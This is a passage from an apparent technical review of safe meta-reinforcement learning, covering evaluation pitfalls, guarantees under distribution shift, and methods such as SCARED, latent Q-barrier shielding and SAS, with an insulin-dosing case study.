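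Results should show cost against the number of episodes or time steps on the new task. Gradient-based methods usually report costs per update, and in-context methods report them per episode, which can make comparisons misleading. Suppose a gradient-based agent exceeds the cost limit by 1 in each of the 20 episodes it needs for its first update and is safe afterwards, while an in-context agent exceeds it by 3 in each of its first three episodes and is then safe. On a graph with one point per update or episode, the gradient-based agent looks safer because it peaks at 1 and the other peaks at 3. But its total excess is 20, compared with 9 for the in-context agent.

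Averaging costs over different limits can hide violations. In their main comparison on the grid, Moeini and colleagues averaged costs over 100 limits between 1 and 10. An agent that always incurred a cost of 3, whatever its limit, would be well below the average limit of 5.5 but would exceed its own limit in about 22 per cent of the tests. Moeini and colleagues also plotted the highest episode cost against each limit, which would reveal these violations. Khattar and colleagues compared costs with an average of the limits on different tasks, which can hide violations in the same way.

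*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that an algorithm's performance often depends mostly on its settings. In its original evaluation, SimPLe outperformed an older algorithm, Rainbow, on a set of Atari games, but later researchers found that Rainbow was much stronger when properly tuned. In CRAX, changing one setting that limits the size of policy updates raised the reward of three methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous leader, FOCOPS.

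Li and colleagues used the same settings for all three of their methods, but settings that suit one method may make another perform worse. Moeini and colleagues tuned the baselines separately. Differences in tuning may be one reason for the conflicting results on Xu and Zhu's method.

The choice of tasks for tuning also matters. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) acknowledges that its settings were chosen using the same evaluation episodes that produced the final scores. Its protocol is otherwise strict. It reports results for the final model instead of the best one seen during training, and it includes a run that collapsed.

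Training the same algorithm with a different random seed can produce a very different policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that even repeated runs with identical settings can diverge substantially on a simulated racing task. Cho and Sun used three seeds, as did Li and colleagues, while Khattar and colleagues used ten runs.

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks to find out how many seeds are enough. The 95 per cent confidence interval was, on average, plus or minus 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slowly. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs had similar results by chance.

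Cho and Sun's graphs show results from three seeds with shaded bands of one standard error, which can make the results look more reliable than they are. If the variation between seeds is roughly normal, a 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.3 times as wide as the shaded band.

The interquartile mean, a standard remedy for unreliable averages, can hide safety failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this measure, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If the cost limit is 5, and nine seeds have a cost of 2 while one has a cost of 60, the interquartile mean is 2, which is within the limit, but the ordinary mean is 7.8. The same work recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. It summarizes results across seeds with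 the interquartile mean, but also reports the share of safe episodes and the largest violation over all 10,000 episodes.

### A test that would allow comparison

A better test would use 300 held-out tasks that differ in both their dynamics and their hazards but share at least one safe policy. The agent's sensors could detect the hazards in only half of the tasks. Every method would have the same number of episodes on each task, say 20, and researchers would count violations from the first episode. They would train each method with ten seeds and tune each equally on a separate set of tasks. The comparison would include an unconstrained agent, a safe policy that never adapts, and an agent that knows which task it faces.

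After every episode, the simulator would run a copy of the agent for 100 extra episodes to estimate its expected cost and its cost in the worst tenth of episodes. For each limit, the results would include the share of tasks on which any policy clearly exceeded the limit, the total excess, and the highest cost on any task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) also recommends reporting the severity of violations and the range of settings tried in tuning. Reward would come last, as in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares rewards only among methods that meet the cost limit.

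At 1,000 steps per episode, the extra episodes would require six billion steps for each method. At the highest speeds that Tomilin and colleagues measured, simulating a simple robot for that many steps would take at least three and a half days in Safety-Gymnasium but under two hours in CRAX.

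## Do constraints hold on tasks unlike those in training?

Researchers usually test an agent on tasks it did not see in training, but these tasks may still be much like the training tasks. Li and colleagues drew the training and test speeds of their simulated cheetah from the same distribution, so almost every test speed had a training speed close by. An agent can handle such a task by interpolating between tasks it already knows. Moeini and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach goals on the black squares of a chessboard. A goal on a white square is new to the agent, but it lies between black squares.

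Extrapolation means handling tasks outside the training range, as when a robot trained on floors from dry rubber to wet tile has to cross ice. The edge of that range is hard to locate when tasks differ in several ways at once. If friction, payload and motor strength each have ten levels, there are 1,000 combinations, and 100 training tasks cover at most a tenth of them. A robot with weak motors and a heavy load on a slippery floor may face a combination it never trained on, even though it has trained on each value separately.

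### What changes, and how the agent finds out

A new task can differ from the training tasks in its dynamics, hazard positions, cost function or cost limit, and some of these changes are harder to detect than others.

| What changes | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | By moving, often before it incurs any cost |
| Hazard positions | By sensing the hazards, or by hitting them if it has no suitable sensor |
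| Cost function | From the costs it incurs, unless somebody describes the new rule |
| Cost limit | From the user, who sets the limit |

A walking robot can detect a change in friction from a small slip before it falls. If a new rule forbids the left side of a corridor, the robot can learn this only by entering that side and incurring a cost, which it must then remember. It doesn't have to infer a lower cost limit, but its policy must still be able to act more cautiously than it did in training.

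Most experiments outside the training range have changed the dynamics or hazard positions. Adaptive shielding worked with physical parameters beyond those in training, and Meta-CPO kept its cost below the limit on larger circles with more hazards. COSTA, the main method for cost functions that change between tasks, has been tested only on small numbers of tasks.

### How far does a safety proof reach?

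Ni and Kamgarpour guarantee safety only on tasks drawn from the training distribution and leave distribution shift to future work. However, the bound behind their guarantee applies to any two tasks. A policy's expected cost changes by at most L times the distance between them, where L is 190 for a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that stays below the cost limit by a margin ξ on one task is therefore feasible on every task within a distance of ξ/L. A margin of 1 covers a distance of 1/190, or about 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.99, L rises to 19,900 and the same margin covers a distance of only 0.00005.

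This distance is the largest difference in any part of the task, so a distance of 0.005 means that no action in any state may lead somewhere different more than 0.5 per cent of the time. A single icy tile can break this condition, even if the robot never visits it.

The bound does not cover new hazard positions. If a hazard moves onto a square where stepping used to cost 0 and now costs 1, the distance between the tasks is 1, which is 190 times the distance the bound allows. The bound is most useful for changes in the cost limit, which are not multiplied by the factor L, so lowering the limit by 0.3 reduces the margin by 0.3.

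This worst case is realistic enough that engineers can't ignore it. Suppose a robot that falls cannot get up and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. It never falls on the training floors. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling at each step on the new floor, its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9, which is almost half of a margin of 1. A 1.2 per cent chance uses up the whole margin. If the robot could get up at once, the chance could reach 11 per cent before it used up the same margin. The bound has to allow for lasting damage because it doesn't account for what happens after a fall.

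The bound also ignores the direction of the change. In Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld, the margin can be at most 0.15 if the largest cost is scaled to 1, so the bound covers a distance of at most 0.0008. The shared safe policy comes from the noisiest task, which has a noise level of 0.5, while a typical test task has a level of 0.3. These two tasks are 0.15 apart, about 190 times what the bound allows, yet the policy remains feasible because the noise decreases. A policy that takes the shortcut may well fail if the noise rises by the same amount.

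Engineers can use this when they know which conditions are harsher, for example by training a robot on a floor more slippery than any it is expected to meet. But hazard positions often have no harshest case, because an obstacle on the left makes one route dangerous and another comparatively safe.

### SCARED: one network and a remaining budget

SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), which Moeini and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, is an in-context method meant for tasks outside the training distribution. A transformer with fixed weights reads the current state, the context and the remaining budget, and outputs the next action. The context includes costs and carries over between episodes, so the agent can take into account an obstacle it hit three episodes ago. The budget starts each episode at the cost limit d and falls by the amount of each cost. If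 the limit is 5 and the agent has hit two obstacles at a cost of 1 each, it has 3 left and can become more careful.

Meta-training aims to solve

- maximise the expected value of R₁ + … + R_K;
- subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ d for every episode k from 1 to K,

where Rₖ and Cₖ are the total reward and cost of episode k on the same task. The constraint applies to the first episode as much as to the last, so this is a form of anytime safety.

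The textbook approach would use K Lagrange multipliers, one for each episode. The designer would then have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates whenever a training run was short. In the grid experiments, this version was harder to tune and less stable than SCARED. An ordinary single multiplier has a different flaw, because it keeps penalising cost in episodes that are already within the limit. SCARED uses a single multiplier λ but applies it only to the excess:

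maximise E[R₁ + … + R_K] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[Cₖ] − d).

After each policy update, λ changes in proportion to the worst episode's expected cost minus the limit, but never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 8, 5 and 2. The differences from the limit would sum to zero, because the first and last cancel. SCARED uses only the worst episode's difference, which is 3, so it raises λ.

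This form of penalty also helps with the delivery robot that carries cheap parcels on one task and valuable ones on another. No single weight on the robot's whole cost suited both tasks. If a weight of 3 applies only to cost above the limit, the best speed is 1 on both tasks. Driving more slowly would lose reward without avoiding any penalty, and driving faster would add more penalty than reward. Any larger weight gives the same best speed. Optimisation researchers call this kind of penalty exact because a finite weight is enough to keep the cost within the limit, which is not true of a penalty on the squared excess.

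A fixed point of this procedure is a combination of policy and λ that further updates would leave unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at every fixed point is feasible and optimal for the constrained problem, and that every optimal policy gives a fixed point when λ is large enough. The proof assumes that suitable multipliers exist, and it does not show that training reaches a fixed point.

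The theorem also does not establish how the policy will behave on an unfamiliar task, and its proof includes no measure of how much a new task differs from the training tasks. The constrained problem refers to new tasks, but training can only estimate its expectations on the tasks available. A network could satisfy every constraint on those tasks and still infer the wrong context when obstacles appear in unusual places.

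The training algorithm also differs from the theorem in a way that may make it stricter. It adjusts λ using the costs of individual recorded episodes rather than expected costs, and it penalises the policy's predicted cost only on steps from episodes that went over the limit. A policy with an acceptable average cost still has some high-cost episodes, and these can raise λ.

### Safe algorithm distillation

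Moeini and colleagues built a baseline called safe algorithm distillation, which extends the imitation method of Laskin's group to handle costs. They ran PPO-Lagrangian, a standard single-task method with a learned penalty, on the training tasks and recorded its behaviour throughout learning, from early collisions to nearly safe actions. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far and from targets for the remaining reward and cost.

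At meta-test time, the user has to supply both a reward target and a cost target, and the two may be impossible to meet together. For example, a robot cannot reach a distant goal at zero cost if obstacles block every route. SCARED takes only the cost budget and maximizes reward within it.

The stored data must also cover many trade-offs between reward and cost, which takes a lot of experience. On the grid, safe algorithm distillation used about 4 million environment steps and a network of 25 million weights, compared with 1 million steps and 6 million weights for SCARED. A variant that needs fewer resources, which imitates a good policy with random noise added, did not generalise to the unfamiliar layouts. The noise makes the policy wander, but the resulting data contain no examples of an agent learning to avoid an obstacle after hitting it.

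### From the centre to the edge

The benchmark's navigation tasks have hidden goals and obstacles. They take place on the 9 × 9 grid or use a simulated point robot or car without lidar. The agent starts at the centre, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal.

Obstacles and goals are concentrated around the centre in training and towards the edge in testing. The probability that one appears at a given position is proportional to e^(−αD) in training and e^(αD) in testing, where D is the distance from the centre and α = 0.5.

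Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely as α grows toward infinity, but the shift is milder at the value they used. By the formula, a single draw puts an obstacle on the outermost ring of the grid about a fifth of the time in training and three fifths in testing. A typical training layout, with 25 obstacles, therefore has several at the edge, but training layouts rarely have most of the obstacles and the goal there.

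The shift also makes the start of the task safer. An obstacle is next to the starting square in about a quarter of training draws, but in only about 3 per cent of test draws. The agent's first few moves are therefore less likely to hit an obstacle, and the danger comes later, when it searches the edge for the goal. The opposite shift, from edge to centre, would be a harder test of the first episode, but the benchmark does not include it.

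Because the agent can find an obstacle only by hitting it, safety here means keeping collisions within a budget. An agent with a budget of 10 may collide ten times per episode and still count as safe. This may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, but not for a car among pedestrians.

Moeini and colleagues describe the remaining tasks, the target speeds for the cheetah and ant, as unseen tasks from within the training distribution, so success on them is evidence of interpolation.

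### How SCARED performed

SCARED's returns rose and its episode costs fell as the context grew in all five environments. Safe algorithm distillation also improved on both measures on the grid, but more slowly. With the point robot and the car, its returns improved but its costs did not fall. With the ant, it got worse on both measures over successive episodes. MAML with a fixed penalty did not achieve safe adaptation with good returns in any environment. SafeMeta, the SCARED paper's run of Xu and Zhu's method, did not reduce its violations on the speed tasks.

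The methods also responded differently to the budget. SCARED earned more total reward when it had a larger budget. Its highest episode cost followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. On the grid, safe algorithm distillation did quite well with small budgets but earned less as the budget grew. MAML with a penalty, like SafeMeta, behaved the same whatever the budget.

This is good evidence that the network has learned to use its budget, but the tests did not include budgets outside the training range. On the grid, training used budgets from 1 to 15 and testing used budgets from 1 to 10. For the point robot and the car, both ranges were 10 to 50. An agent trained only with budgets of at least 10 might not respond properly to a budget of 2.

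Many of the budgets were also generous. In a later experiment with the same ranges for these two robots, SCARED's average cost per episode after the first episode or two was about 4 with the point robot and 3 with the car, while the average budget was 30. Neither study included an in-context agent that ignored costs, so it is hard to tell how much of the compliance came from safety training. The tightest budgets on the grid were more demanding. With a budget near 1 in the later experiment, SCARED became so cautious that its total return over 50 episodes stayed below 10, when reaching the goal every time would have earned 50.

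### Checking each action against the budget

That later experiment comes from Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that SCARED uses the remaining budget only as an input to its network and doesn't check a proposed action against the budget before executing it. On an unfamiliar task, the frozen policy may therefore exceed the budget or leave it unused.

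*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that a limit on total cost does not directly prevent a dangerous decision, and that the same action can be riskier in some conditions than in others. Its shield converts this total limit into a limit for each state, which changes as conditions change.

The latent Q-barrier instead predicts how much cost will follow each action. During meta-training, four critics learn to estimate the cost from the current step to the end of the episode. They use a compressed description of the state and context, called a latent state. At meta-test, the shield takes the highest of the four estimates, Q(a), and compares it with the remaining budget B. It multiplies the policy's probability of each action by

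exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B))

and rescales the results. Actions that fit the budget keep their full weight. On tasks with continuous actions, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy and weights those.

Suppose an agent would take a shortcut with probability 0.8 and a detour with probability 0.2, and their predicted costs are 4 and 1. The shield changes nothing if the budget is 4 or more, but with a budget of 2 it lowers the probability of the shortcut to 0.35. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues call this a soft shield because the agent may still take the shortcut. They chose it over a strict cut-off because a small error in the critics could move an action across the cut-off.

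The deployed shield is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 on the grid and speed tasks and by 1.5 for the point robot and the car. With the 1.5 multiplier, an action with a predicted cost of 45 can go unpenalized when only 30 units remain.

The theorem behind the shield covers one step at a time. If the agent takes an action a with margin B − Q(a), at least one candidate action at the next step will have a margin no smaller than this, minus two error terms. The first is how far the critics underestimate cost from one step to the next, and the second is how far the latent model mispredicts the next state. These errors add up over an episode, so an average error of 0.1 per decision allows an excess of 7.5 after 75 decisions. The soft shield adds to this whenever it picks an action other than the lowest-cost one. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues state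 that the theorem does not certify the safety of the whole system. When they tested a related condition on the critics, it held on 70 to 90 per cent of transitions, depending on the environment.

### What the shield changed

The shield and SCARED were tested on the same 100 tasks in each environment. The table shows average returns and costs per episode. For the point robot and the car, the cost averages leave out the first episodes, and the paper gives no matching figures for returns.

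| Environment | Budgets | Return, SCARED | Return, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1–15 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 0–5 | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0–5 | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Point robot, from episode 3 | 10–50 | – | – | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car, from episode 2 | 10–50 | – | – | 2.95 | 2.37 |

The omission matters because the shielded point robot and car incurred more cost than SCARED in the first episode. In a separate comparison that averaged over budgets and whole runs, the shield mainly improved returns, raising them by 36 per cent for the point robot and 10 per cent for the car. It lowered cost by only 2 per cent and 1 per cent, respectively.

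The benefit was clearer on the grid, where the shielded agent stayed within a budget near 1 and earned a total return above 40. Across all environments, the shielded agent's average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. SafeMeta could exceed the budget by a wide margin, with an average cost of about 6 on the cheetah when the budget was 1.

Part of the improvement over SCARED comes from the training that supports the shield. On the grid, learning to predict the next latent state produced a better representation, which accounts for much of the gain in return. Without any shield, this training raised the return from 0.63 to 0.81, but it also raised the cost from 1.66 to 2.00. Adding the shield's check on actions roughly halved the cost to 0.92 and raised the return to 0.90.

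The cheetah was the exception, with the shield cutting its cost by 81 per cent and its return by 39 per cent. The latent model's prediction error was 5 to 18 times as large as in the other environments, and in about a fifth of the decisions made with some budget left, none of the eight candidate actions passed the check. Drawing more candidates hardly helped. The cheetah's test speeds came from the training range, so prediction error can be large even on familiar tasks. A strict version of the shield earned a higher return than the soft one but also incurred more cost.

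### Running for longer than in training

The number of episodes can also exceed the range used in training. The point robot and the car trained with a context of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues let the shielded agents continue for 100 episodes on the same task, always giving the network the most recent 1,500 steps.

| Episode | Point robot, return | Point robot, cost | Car, return | Car, cost |
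|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 50 | – | – | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 11.5 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

The point robot's cost grew almost sevenfold, and the car almost stopped reaching the goal. The input was not longer than in training, so its contents are probably the cause. By episode 50, the context window holds only late episodes, whereas in training the context always began with the agent's first attempts at the task.

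On the grid, an agent trained with a context of about ten episodes had a cost of 1.1 in the tenth episode and 4.7 in the fiftieth. An agent trained with 50 episodes had a higher cost in the tenth episode, 2.4, but a lower one in the fiftieth, 0.6. An engineer could clear the context every 20 episodes, but the agent would then forget where the obstacles were and have to hit them again.

These failures are a problem for a method whose appeal is that it improves with experience. A gradient-based agent can also get worse as it continues to learn, but it does not need its context to resemble the contexts in training. *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025) describes the need for this resemblance as a general weakness of in-context methods, especially when they learn from stored data. The paper is about performance, but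 the same weakness affects safety if an agent uses its context to decide what is dangerous. COSTA's experiments showed how serious the consequences of misidentifying a task can be.

### When the training data come from elsewhere

An agent trained only on stored data may face a changed environment as soon as it is deployed. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called SAS. Before acting, the pretrained transformer generates several imagined trajectories. SAS keeps those that satisfy a Lyapunov condition and adds them to the transformer's context. The transformer then tends to continue in the same way, without any change to its weights.

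A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that should not rise along an acceptable trajectory, much as the energy of a pendulum with friction only falls. Suppose a robot is safe whenever this number is below 10. If the number starts at 6 and never rises, the robot stays safe. A trajectory that passes this check therefore gives the network an example of staying inside a safe region.

Across tests in Safety Gymnasium and the MuJoCo simulator, SAS reduced costs and failures while returns stayed the same or improved. The agent can usefully obtain examples without colliding with anything, but those examples come from its own predictions. An agent trained on dry floors may predict that a turn is safe when it would skid on ice, and the check would approve that turn. SCARED's context contains real costs from the new task, which can correct a mistaken prediction, but only after the agent has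 incurred them. The two methods could be combined, with imagined examples for the first episode and real ones afterwards.

### Evidence from outside navigation and locomotion

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests eight ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the agent cannot observe these traits directly.

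For each of three kinds of treatment and three age groups, the researchers trained a policy on a single patient. They then tested it on nine other patients without further training, over seven simulated days instead of one. They measured the share of time in which blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
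| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% |

Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. For CPO, that means about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. The eighth, PCPO, did not decline, but it had performed badly from the start. These results show that meeting a constraint in training is weak evidence that an algorithm will meet it for a new patient. They do not show how a meta-trained agent would fare, because none of the algorithms uses meta-learning and there was only one training patient.

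A shield recovered much of the loss. It predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours for each of several recommendations, and makes the policy less likely to choose those that would take it out of range. To make each prediction, it combines several learned models and weights them to fit the patient's recent history. For patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points, to 95 per cent, and PPO-Lagrangian's by 14 points. Gains were smaller in the other groups, and for three algorithms glucose became more variable in patients without a pump. PCPO barely improved, because the shield can only choose among the actions the policy proposes.

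The shield's guarantee depends on how large its prediction errors are. It requires predicted glucose to stay above 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the probability that the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 is at most α, an action that meets this requirement keeps the patient above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. But the shield pauses its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because noise in that range caused repeated, needless corrections. The patient then depends on the original policy, and below 60 a fixed rule triggers carbohydrates. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also warn that an unannounced meal or sudden illness or stress could invalidate the forecasts.

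Treating diabetes is a harder test of adaptation than a grid with hidden obstacles, because a doctor cannot let an agent discover a patient's limits by exceeding them. It also resembles the friction problem more than the obstacle problem, because glucose readings show how a patient responds to small doses before any harm occurs, so a model can adapt without violations.

So far, experiments on real machines have mainly tested changed dynamics. SafeDPA's car dragged objects that were absent from its training, and LBA-CBF kept a vehicle safe as wind, payload and friction changed. *Failure-Aware RL* reduces failures while a pretrained robot arm learns in the real world, but it fine-tunes the arm's policy one task at a time. SCARED and the latent Q-barrier have been tested only in simulation, on a benchmark designed by largely the same researchers. A modest next step would be to test a real wheeled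 robot in a padded room with obstacles its sensors cannot detect. Researchers could move the obstacles between tasks, and collisions would do no damage.
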